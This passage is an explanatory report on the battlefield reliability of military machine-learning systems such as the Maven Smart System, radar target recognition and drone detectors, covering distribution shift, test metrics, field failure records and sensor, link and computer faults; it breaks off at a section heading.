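# Battlefield readiness of machine-learning systems: reliability, failure and maintenance in the field

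## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be ready for the battlefield?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples instead of written rules. To build software that recognises trucks, developers give a computer many pictures of trucks and other things, and an automatic procedure adjusts a formula until the formula can tell them apart. Armed forces use such software to find and classify objects in sensor data (automatic target recognition), help vehicles navigate, and help staffs choose between courses of action. A system is ready for the battlefield when there is good evidence that it will do a particular job in the places and weather in which soldiers will use it, against the opposition they will face, and when someone can keep it working there.

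The US military's flagship system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, a software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, vision models search live drone and satellite video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each. Analysts check the labels, and a user can then compare the weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen. Language models let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. The Joint Staff, the combatant commands and NATO allies all use it. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense announced that it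 would become a program of record, which is a formally approved program with its own budget line. CSIS gives figures for the system's speed and scale, but not for how often its labels are right under different conditions.

### How a model learns, and what its test score covers

A small reconnaissance drone is a simpler and better example. It carries a camera, and its software draws a box around each vehicle in the picture and labels it as a tank, a truck or a car.

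The trained component at the centre of that software is the model, a long formula that turns an image into boxes and labels using adjustable numbers called weights. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). To set them, developers collect images, and people mark and label every vehicle. Those labels serve as the correct answers, or ground truth. A training program runs an image through the model, compares the output with the ground truth, computes a penalty for the difference, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this for many images. After training, the weights usually stay fixed until someone trains the model again.

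A formula with that many weights can fit coincidences in the training data as well as real patterns. If most of the tank pictures came from one desert range, sand may count as evidence of a tank. This is called overfitting, and developers guard against it by keeping some images out of training. They use some of these images, the validation data, to compare versions and adjust settings during development. They leave the rest, the test data, untouched until the end. The test data are commonly 10 to 30 per cent of the collection. For operational tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds an independent test set, which the developers never see and which includes examples unlike the training data.

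Suppose the test images contain 100 tanks, and the model labels 90 objects as tanks, 72 of them correctly. Its recall, the share of real tanks it found, is 72 per cent. Its precision, the share of its tank labels that were right, is 80 per cent. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that were right.

Every such score is an average over the conditions in the test images. Overall accuracy is the sum of p(c) × a(c) over all conditions, where p(c) is the share of images from condition c and a(c) is the model's accuracy in that condition. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test images show bare ground in summer, where the model is right 95 per cent of the time, and 100 show snow, where it is right 45 per cent of the time. The score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 90 per cent. If the drone flies only over snow in January, accuracy falls to 45 per cent, although the model has not changed. If the test had included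 no snow images, the score would have been 95 per cent, and the test would not have measured the model's accuracy in January conditions. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between development data and field data.

### The model and the system around it

The model is only one part of the drone system, which also includes the camera, the onboard computer, the radio, the operator's tablet, the files that the software relies on, the operator and the unit's procedures. Cruickshank (2023) writes in *An AI-Ready Military Workforce* that machine learning is typically a relatively small component of a military product. In the drone system, light from the scene reaches the camera, and an edge device, a small computer on the drone with limited power, runs the model on each frame. A radio link carries the video and the model's bounding boxes to the ground, where the operator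 decides what to report. Failures can occur at seven points along this path.

| Point | Example of a failure | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Snow covers the trucks, or their crews hang nets over them | A normal picture with boxes missing or wrong |
| Sensor | Condensation on the lens blurs the image | A poorer picture |
| Link | Jamming cuts or delays the video | A frozen or broken picture |
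| Computer | The processor overheats and skips frames | Boxes that lag or vanish |
| Data | The file of vehicle types predates a new enemy truck | Usually nothing |
| Model | A farm tractor gets the label "tank" | A box like any other |
| Operator | A tired soldier approves labels without looking | Nothing, until somebody else checks |

Faults in the link or the computer are usually easy to notice, but the screen still looks normal when the data is old, the labels are wrong or the operator is inattentive.

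A test of the model alone covers one row of the table and part of another. Even those results may not hold on the drone, because engineers often have to compress a model to fit it onto a small computer. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to consider the effects of this compression. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) divides testing into three stages: the model by itself, the integrated system, and the system after deployment. It reports much research on the first stage and little on the other two. The think tank CNAS (2025) also cautions that technical measures may not track performance in operations. A better score on test images is useful, but it may add little if the drone loses its link whenever it passes behind a hill.

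### Reliability, availability and maintainability

Engineers define the reliability of equipment as the probability that it will do its task without failure for a stated interval under stated conditions. OPTEVFOR's *Operational Suitability Evaluation Handbook* (2022), which the US Navy's operational testers use, gives the example of a system that runs for 500 hours and has 20 failures serious enough to take away an essential function. Its mean time between failures is therefore 25 hours. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, the reliability for a mission of t hours is e^(−t/25). For a ten-hour mission this is e^(−0.4), or 0.67, so about one mission in three will have a serious failure even though the mean time between failures is two and a half times the length of the mission.

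Maintainability is the ease of getting a failed item working again, and its usual measure is the mean time to repair. Availability is the share of time in which the system is fit for use. Glenn, Dube and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook*, the Navy's guide for programme managers, tie the three together in one formula:

availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair + mean logistics delay)

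The last term is time spent waiting for parts or people. If the drone's camera mount breaks every 25 hours, and a new one takes 24 hours to arrive and one hour to fit, availability is 25 ÷ 50, or one half. Keeping spare mounts on hand would raise availability far more than a more skilful mechanic could, because the mechanic could shorten only the hour of fitting.

All of this suits the motors, the camera and the radio, but it suits the model only in part. Glenn and colleagues explain that physical stress breaks materials down in a predictable way, whereas software fails when it encounters a situation that its design did not provide for. Software with a good record can also become unreliable because its inputs change. A model's design provides for roughly the situations in its training images. Its weights will be the same in ten years, but its inputs will change when the enemy buys new trucks,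 the drone unit switches to a cheaper camera, or the leaves come off the trees.

Testers can still count a model's failures. OPTEVFOR lets them replace hours with rounds or miles where those fit the equipment better, and wrong labels per thousand vehicles would be a natural unit for the drone. The problem is the assumption of a constant failure rate, because a model's errors bunch together. A truck under a net that gets the wrong label in one frame will probably get it in the next, and a week of fog may bring more errors than a whole summer. The Department of Defense guidebook describes errors in model outputs as unpredictable in both timing and size, and concludes that measuring a model's reliability will require new metrics beyond mean time between failures.

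A further and more important mismatch is that a model, unlike a pump, can fail without stopping. It keeps producing labels at the same speed and in the same format after it has stopped being right. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test force, defines a software fault as an interruption of the system's operation. If a missile's navigation software freezes and the missile flies into the sea, the fault counts against reliability. If the missile flies into the sea because programmers mistakenly wrote the guidance code to stop steering after ten seconds, the software ran as designed, so the loss counts against effectiveness, which testers score separately. Under these rules, a drone whose model labels every tractor as a tank could get perfect scores for reliability and availability.

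The rule makes sense for the people who fix the system, because a crash and a design error need different repairs. But it means that a reliability figure for a machine-learning system is of little use until the reader knows whether it includes wrong answers. It should include them, though they are hard to count because a soldier looking at a box on a screen seldom has the ground truth to compare it with. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that even testers often lack it.

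Repairing a model also differs from repairing hardware. Standard Pentagon reliability analysis assumes that a repair returns an item to a state "as good as new", according to the National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015). That is reasonable when a camera mount is replaced, but restarting the drone's computer only reloads the model with the same weights and the same error about tractors. To remove the error, someone has to collect and label pictures of tractors, retrain the model and test it again, and the new model may have faults of its own. The time to repair has to include all of that work, rather than only the time to reboot.

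### A stated task under stated conditions

OPTEVFOR does not count a failure in its reliability scores if it occurs outside the environment the system was designed for. This rule is fair for a machine with a written specification, but for a model it depends heavily on the operating envelope, which is the stated conditions under which there is evidence that the system works.

An aircraft's envelope might be a range of altitudes and speeds, plus the permissible weather. Inside it, performance mostly changes smoothly, and designers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as those near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most machine-learning models. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that small changes in input can cause sudden large changes in output, so weak spots may be scattered through the envelope instead of along its edge. If the drone camera works at 300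 and 500 metres, it probably works at 400, but the two tests do not establish that. Testers therefore have to search for the worst cases as well as measure average performance.

The evidence comes from two kinds of test, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, compares. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are building the system, to find faults and check it against its technical specifications. Operational testing puts the system in the hands of typical users, in conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can accomplish the mission with it. Operational tests are usually harder to pass. Glenn and colleagues cite a finding that 75 per cent of defence programmes do worse in operational than in developmental testing, and attribute much of the gap to the easier conditions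 of developmental tests. The figure is for defence programmes in general, but nothing about machine learning suggests a smaller gap.

In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams treats a statement of reliability as complete only when it gives a probability, a function, a time and a set of conditions. A claim of readiness needs the same details. "The drone camera is ready" has no definite meaning. A usable claim might cover two-hour daylight flights between 200 and 500 metres, over farmland without snow, with a working video link and an operator who checks every detection. It would state that on these flights the system will find at least 90 per cent of the armoured vehicles in view, and that at least 95 flights in 100 will finish without a breakdown. A Technology Readiness Level, which grades the maturity of a technology from 1 to 9, includes none of this detail. The claim would not cover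 flights over a city, or flights without the operator, until the system had been tested under those conditions.

Any judgment that a system is ready also needs a date. The National Academies committee is certain that fielded models will encounter conditions absent from their training data, and concludes that they therefore need maintenance. Cruickshank expects soldiers to do at least some of this maintenance themselves, as technicians who check a model against new data and adjust it when its performance has slipped.

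## Why does accuracy fall between the laboratory and the field?

Accuracy falls mostly because of distribution shift. To describe the shift exactly, let x be an input, such as one frame from the drone's camera, and let y be the correct answer for it, such as "tank". The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of meeting that picture and that answer together. It splits into factors in two ways:

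p(x,y) = p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each kind of picture occurs, and p(y|x) is how likely each answer is for a given picture. p(y) is how often each answer occurs, and p(x|y) describes the range of pictures that one kind of object produces. A test score is a safe guide to accuracy in the field only if p(x,y) stays the same. Piratla's doctoral thesis, *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2022), distinguishes three kinds of shift by the factor that changes.

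In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The drone unit's move from summer fields to snow is an example, because the images look different but a tank in the snow is still a tank. A dirty lens has a similar effect.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, though the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a unit might move from the front line, where one vehicle in five is a tank, to a rear area where one in a hundred is, while the tanks look the same in both places.

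In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same picture now has a different correct label. If the enemy starts to move troops in white civilian vans, the correct label for a picture of such a van may change from "civilian" to "military transport".

The three kinds of shift need different repairs. Covariate shift usually requires pictures from the new conditions, while concept shift requires new labels, possibly on old pictures. For label shift, engineers who know the new share of targets can often correct the model's confidence scores with a formula, without changing its weights. Deployments tend to involve all three, and any of them can also develop slowly after fielding.

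### Rare targets and false alarms

Label shift is the easiest to work out on paper. Take a detector with a sensitivity of 90 per cent (sensitivity is another name for recall) and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, which means that it flags 5 per cent of the objects that are not targets. If π is the share of objects that are targets, then

precision = 0.9π ÷ (0.9π + 0.05(1 − π))

Suppose the test set has 1,000 objects, of which 200 are targets. The detector flags 180 of the targets and 40 of the other 800 objects, so 180 of its 220 alarms are right, a precision of 82 per cent. In the rear area only 10 objects in 1,000 are targets. The detector flags 9 of them and about 50 of the other 990, so its precision is 15 per cent. An operator who had learned to expect four in five alarms to be right now finds that more than five in six are false, even though the model and the kinds of vehicle are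 the same.

To get back to 82 per cent without missing more targets, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. They could raise the confidence level at which the detector reports an object, but it would then miss more real targets.

Searches of large areas are prone to false detections because most of what a satellite or drone sees is not a target. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that the Maven software was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after US forces began to use it for Ukraine. At that rate, a search of an area 20 kilometres by 20 kilometres would produce 4,000 false detections. The review does not give the number of correct detections, which is needed to calculate the software's precision.

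### The field record

The best-known military example is a US Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described in 2021. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One that December, reports that an experimental target recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost straight above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 per cent. Calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy, had therefore failed as well, and an operator could not have used the score to pick out the wrong answers.

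Simpson blamed the training data. That is probably right, but the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at the same time, so the test cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the angle. The article also does not give the number of images or the accuracy before the change.

Project Maven's early software, which US forces tried in Somalia in 2017, labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. According to The Economist, the models improved with work and reached success rates of 70 per cent in Afghanistan, but dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow ground.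 Manson told The Wire China that the Philippine figure was 30 per cent or lower and that the objects there were different too.

The next test was Ukraine, from February 2022. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, so they were useless for assessing battle damage. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson explains that US staff collected satellite pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the models on them, sometimes overnight. Scores began to recover. By May, Kraus writes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing likely targets to the Ukrainians.

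These percentages come from a journalist's interviews about a largely secret programme, and neither The Economist nor Manson's interview defines "success". They may mix recall with precision, so they are best read as rough magnitudes. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, because the models failed in two new theatres and new pictures from Ukraine brought the scores there back up. The record does not show how much each cause contributed, because a move from Afghanistan to the Philippines changes the background, light, vehicles and share of targets all at once.

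### MSTAR and the idea of extended operating conditions

Radar researchers have tried since the 1990s to change one condition at a time. They use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radio echoes collected by a moving antenna and works at night and through cloud. A vehicle in a SAR picture is mainly a pattern of bright points where metal surfaces return the signal, and this pattern changes a great deal with the angle of view. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can't simply carry over methods from ordinary photographs because radar and optical images differ.

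The US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA released MSTAR, the research field's standard set of radar images, in the 1990s. The part that most researchers use shows ten types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank. Under its standard operating condition, researchers train a model on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees. They then test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees, so the training and test images are almost alike.

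Under extended operating conditions, researchers deliberately make the test images differ from the training images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still trains the model on images taken at 17 degrees, but tests it on images taken at 30 or 45 degrees, on versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry vehicle that differ from those in training, or on images with added noise. Other researchers hide part of the vehicle or change the resolution. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) put the number of such set-ups at more than 50.

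Neural networks now score about 99 per cent under the standard MSTAR test condition. This score is of little use for judging readiness, because most of the public MSTAR images come from a single grassy site. More than half of all studies in this research area still use those images.

### Recognising the background instead of the vehicle

Covariate shift can make a model trained on pictures of tanks at a desert range less accurate in snow, even though the tanks themselves haven't changed. According to Piratla, this happens because models rely not just on how a tank looks but also on features that go with the answer only in the training data, such as the sand. Test images from the same range show the same sand, so testing on them doesn't expose the problem.

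Piratla illustrates this with an old story about a model meant to find tanks in a forest. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days, so the model had learned to tell dull pictures from bright ones, and in the field it did no better than chance. This is only an anecdote, but radar researchers have measured the same effect.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR and got 99.1 per cent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, for both training and testing, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. Accuracy was still 73.3 per cent, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Researchers had warned as early as 2004 that networks could use the background as a shortcut. Nobody outside the original project can fully explain why the background reveals the vehicle type,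 because the details of how the images were collected are not public.

With a newer data set, researchers can measure how a change of background affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene and at four depression angles. They compared ten models. The table gives the best accuracy under each condition, then the results for HiViT and for SARATR-X, which has the same design but was first trained on radar images. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

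| Difference between training and test images | Best of ten models | HiViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.4% | 86.8% | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation of the radar waves | 84.6% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Depression angle (15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 43.1% | 31.4% | 39.9% |
| Scene (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 33.6% | 15.8% | 19.5% |
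| Side from which the radar sees the vehicle | 29.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The best model's accuracy fell by about 7 to 12 percentage points when the radar's settings changed, and by more than 50 when the scene or viewpoint was new. The larger drop is a problem for armed forces because they choose their own radar but have much less control over where the enemy parks its vehicles.

Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on these data to find out how much of the loss in new scenes came from the background. The network scored 96.8 per cent on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8 per cent in new scenes. Blanking out everything outside a square around the vehicle raised the new-scene score to 30.8 per cent, so the distant background was misleading the network, but removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost. The square still contained some nearby ground, because it was 80 pixels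 wide and a typical vehicle is about 45. Better cropping would help a little, but most of the problem would remain because buildings hide parts of vehicles and trees add their own echoes, which makes the vehicle itself look different in a city.

### Gaps in the angles

Shaya also measured how much accuracy falls at an unfamiliar depression angle, with the number of training images fixed at 230 per vehicle type. Models trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on other images from that angle. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same 230 images over two or three angles did not improve accuracy, which depended largely on the distance to the nearest training angle.

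A nearly complete image library is a more worrying case. An air force may have pictures of most vehicles from every angle but of a new enemy vehicle from only one. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and of the other 10 types at only one of them. At a 45-degree gap, filling in most of the library reduced accuracy on the 10 poorly covered types to 9 per cent, from 22 per cent when no type had any images at the test angle. The network assigned almost 90 per cent of their images to the 30 well-covered types, apparently because it had learned to associate the look of that angle with those types.

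An operator would have trouble noticing this, since accuracy on the 30 well-covered types was 69 per cent and the wrong answers named real vehicles. Shaya suggests a simple safeguard: the software can compare the aircraft's known viewing angle with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle, and send the image to an analyst when the gap is large.

### Training on simulated images

Pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers from every side are harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, so developers also train models on synthetic images. For radar, a simulator takes a three-dimensional computer drawing of the vehicle, calculates how radar waves would bounce off it, and produces the resulting image. The image's label is correct because the vehicle is known in advance.

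*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), funded by the French defence ministry, tested how well a model trained only on simulated images could recognise real ones. The researchers took one ready-made drawing from the internet for each of the ten MSTAR vehicles, and their simulator turned these into 21,600 images in about seven minutes on a single graphics card. During training they randomly varied the resolution, noise, background and position of the vehicle to keep the model from depending on any one setting. They also added small distortions chosen to cause as many errors as possible. The model scored about 86 per cent on the real MSTAR test images.

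The result depended on how the simulation treated radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground, which change the bright points in the picture. Accuracy was 78 per cent without these echoes, 79 per cent with perfectly flat ground, and between 82 and 86 per cent with rough ground, depending on its texture. Camus and colleagues reached 87 per cent by mixing nine kinds of rough ground and averaging the answers of five models.

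That is impressive for a model that had never seen a real radar image, though it is 12 points below what networks trained on real ones achieve. Some of the difference may come from the MSTAR background, which appears in the real training images and the test images but not in the simulated ones. The background probably does not explain much, because Shaya's network scored 98.5 per cent using only the central part of real images.

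Results from synthetic data are also fragile. Camus and colleagues cite an earlier method that scored almost 95 per cent when its simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones, but 66 per cent in a slightly less favourable set-up. An intelligence service is unlikely to have such a close match for a new enemy vehicle. The MSTAR vehicles stood on much the same ground, so the 87 per cent score measures accuracy on new images of a familiar kind of place and is weak evidence of accuracy in cities or woodland.

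### How much larger models and broader data help

Many researchers hope that scale will solve the problem. They pretrain a large model on a huge general collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set for the specific task. A model trained on a wider range of images should be less likely to rely on cues such as sand.

In *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023) compared more than 500 models on real-world tasks. More training data, fine-tuning from large pretrained models and combining several models all raised the overall reliability score. However, that score averages five properties, including calibration and resistance to deliberate manipulation, so a higher score need not mean a smaller loss of accuracy under distribution shift. The five properties were also largely independent of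 one another, which is a reason to measure accuracy under shift directly.

For radar, comparing HiViT with SARATR-X shows how much pretraining on radar images helps. When the frequency band changed, pretraining added 18.5 points of accuracy and cut the loss from the change from 16 points to 7. In new scenes it added only 3.7 points. Because it added almost 10 points under familiar conditions, the drop from familiar to new scenes grew from 71 points to 77. The most accurate model in new scenes, at 33.6 per cent, was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

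Shaya's results also suggest that relying on the background lowers accuracy in new scenes. With the vehicle blanked out, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, so it was relying more on the background. Both did poorly in new scenes, where SARATR-X scored 16.8 per cent and the other network 22.8 per cent. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order for the same two designs, so the ranking seems to depend on how each team trained them.

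Training on far more images may still work for radar. SARATR-X was trained on about 180,000 radar images, whereas Corso and colleagues describe a model for ordinary photographs that was trained on 3.5 billion images. Nobody has published a radar model trained on anywhere near that many, and enough radar images may not exist.

Broader training data helps most when it resembles the conditions of use. In Shaya's experiment, a network tested at 45 degrees scored 41 per cent after training at 15 degrees and 71 per cent after training at 30, with the same number of images. Maven's recovery in Ukraine is a less clear example of this. But such data can be slow and expensive to get. According to The Economist, a single Maven algorithm can need up to 10,000 labelled images, and Manson mentions a 700-million-dollar US government contract for labelling alone. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort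 to collect pictures of Chinese ships. The resulting model could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still below what anyone involved wants.

Testers can at least detect the loss of accuracy before soldiers encounter it, by using the independent test set that the Department of Defense manual adds for operational tests. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, also advises evaluators to tell operators which conditions the tests covered.

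## What happens when sensors, links or computers fail?

Even if a model's training data match the battlefield perfectly, the model still depends on its equipment. Lenses get dirty, detectors age, radio links drop out and processors overheat. Operators can see some of these faults on their screens, but others don't show because the model keeps labelling the damaged input.

Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort the faults of cameras, radars and lidars (which measure distance with laser pulses) by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, the sensor's own software, or a combination of these. They point out that public data sets on bad conditions mostly cover weather, so less is known about worn or badly adjusted hardware. Most of the measurements come from research on self-driving cars. They indicate which faults are dangerous,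 but a drone unit could not use the percentages to set its own operating envelope.

### Measuring the damage

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard way to measure these effects. It used software to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of the test. Developers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a model performs on kinds of damage absent from its training data.

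For each corruption c, the score compares the model's error rates at the five levels, E₁ to E₅, with those of an older network called AlexNet, A₁ to A₅:

corruption error(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

The average error over all 15 corruptions is scaled so that AlexNet scores 100 per cent. ResNet-50, a newer network, scored 76.7 per cent, but its error rate on clean images had fallen proportionally further, from AlexNet's 43.5 per cent to 23.9. The newer networks did better on corrupted images because they were more accurate on all images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, those networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

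Researchers have since built similar tests for lidar, for combined sensors and for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine such models on 133 kinds of corrupted image. Severe darkening lowered their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild frosted-glass blur, which would hardly bother a person, lowered it by 8.1. Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy more than 39 of the 42 corruptions did at their highest severity. An operator who judges by eye whether an image is good enough for the model will therefore often be wrong.

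### Lenses and weather

Mud, ice or condensation on a lens blocks or scatters light, and vibration blurs the picture. Both remove the fine edges that distinguish a tank from a truck. Anyone watching the video can see such a fault, but can't see how much it reduces the system's accuracy.

*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports that a car detector using a camera and a lidar together had an average precision of 85.9 on clean data. Average precision is a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. It fell to 80.0 in simulated strong sunlight, 45.1 in fog, 42.0 in rain and 34.6 in snow. For a second detector on another data set, fog lowered the score by less than three points. The two tests differed in fog severity, roads and sensors, so there is no general figure for the effect of fog, and a unit has to measure it on its own system.

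### Detectors that age

Individual pixels in an image sensor become stuck at bright or dark values. *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), a review of research on dating photographs, explains that new defects keep appearing at random positions throughout a camera's life, and that cosmic radiation is a likely cause. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each point and fill in the other two from neighbouring points, so a bad pixel also affects its neighbours in the final image, as *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) describes for cameras in space. A fault in the readout electronics can blank out a whole row, which is easy to see, but a few hot pixels are easy to miss.

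Moderate noise does less damage than bad weather. In Thai and colleagues' tests of the car detector, three kinds of camera noise lowered its score by 3 to 5 points.

Lidars also wear out. A weakening laser shortens their range, and failed beams leave fewer points on each distant vehicle. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed beams in three steps from the input of BEVFusion, a widely used camera-lidar detector. Its overall detection score fell from 70 out of 100 to 63, then 48, then 31. The fault is silent because the detector's output is the same whether it has missed a vehicle or the road is empty.

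As a sensor ages, the model's weights can also become out of date, even if the environment has not changed. *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries* (2025) gives an example from particle physics, where a small model runs inside the detector. In simulations, the model became significantly less accurate as radiation damaged the detector. When the researchers retrained it for each level of damage, the share of useful signals it kept stayed within 7 percentage points of the original.

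### Timing and alignment

A system that combines several sensors needs accurate records of where each one points and when it took each measurement. Heat and vibration can shift a mount slightly, and clocks can drift apart. Suppose the drone's camera is turned one degree away from the direction stored in its software. The label and box for a truck in the picture will still be right, but if the truck is at a horizontal distance of 400 metres, its coordinates will be about 400 × 0.0175, or 7 metres, to one side of its true position.

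In a fused detector, misalignment also harms the labels, because the model combines the image of one place with the lidar points of another. Essl and colleagues tested this with BEVFusion as well. Increasing spatial misalignment reduced its score from 70 to 58, 49 and 42, and increasing time differences reduced it to 63, 54 and 47. These faults are hard to catch because each sensor is delivering good data and would pass its own check, even though the two are misaligned in space or time.

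### Satellite positioning and radio links

A satellite navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. If a jammer drowns them out, the receiver reports that it has no position, and the navigation software has to rely on motion sensors, whose errors grow with time. Spoofing, the sending of false signals, is worse because the receiver calculates a plausible but wrong position. The drone's image model is unaffected in both cases and may label every truck correctly. But the system combines each label with the drone's estimated position, so it can report a truck in the wrong place, an error that a test of the labels alone would miss.

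The effect of a bad radio link depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the drone, a lost link keeps the operator from seeing its detections but doesn't make them less accurate. If it runs on the ground, lost, late or compressed frames affect its input. Saxena and colleagues found that vision-language models often coped well with heavy compression and noise. The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from stretching an image out of shape or resampling it (changing its size in pixels). Shrinking the video to save bandwidth and enlarging it again on the ground may therefore do more harm than compressing it.

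Lost frames matter more in some tasks than in others. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports experiments that ran driving software on a real onboard computer connected to a simulated road. The testers dropped a share of the camera frames, including any that arrived too late to use.

| Frames dropped | Following a vehicle | Sharp turn | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% success | 100% | 97.1% |
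| 2% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

A tester who had tried only vehicle following would have concluded that the software could live with a poor camera connection.

### The onboard computer

Small computers slow down when they get hot, to prevent damage. Pittorino and Roveri (2026), in *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, argue that a model with a fixed configuration will sooner or later miss its deadlines for this reason or because the battery is low. Theirs is a position paper without measurements, but the dropped frames in the table give an idea of the consequences. Even when no frames are dropped, a slow computer's labels arrive late, though they are correct for the frame it processed. If the box around a truck moving at 20 metres a second appears half a second late, the truck is 10 metres further on. The operator may notice the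 lag with a fast vehicle but not with a parked one, for which it hardly matters.

Developers also deliberately reduce numerical precision to make a model fit in memory. A weight stored in 16 bits can take about 65,000 values, while one stored in 4 bits can take only 16. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, this cuts the memory needed from about 15 gigabytes to 4. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) found that blur lowered the score of the 4-bit version of one such model by 3 points more than that of the 16-bit version. The test had only 100 images, so the difference may be chance. More worryingly, the 4-bit model reported about 99.9 per cent confidence in its answers to one set of questions but got only 55.6 per cent of them right. Erol does not establish that compression caused this overconfidence, but a high confidence score from a compressed model does not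 prove that the input was sound.

The rarest of these faults is a flipped bit, when radiation or an electrical disturbance turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into a number with 39 digits. Yuan and Kurdahi describe tests with one, three or five flipped bits in different parts of the driving software. Flips in perception, where the models process the images, did the least damage, and flips in the control software that steers and brakes did the most. One reason is that a wrong steering command acts on the vehicle directly, whereas a wrong box around an object still has to pass through planning, and the next frame may correct it. So protecting only the neural network against flipped bits would leave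 the more vulnerable control software unprotected.

### Why a second sensor can help or hurt

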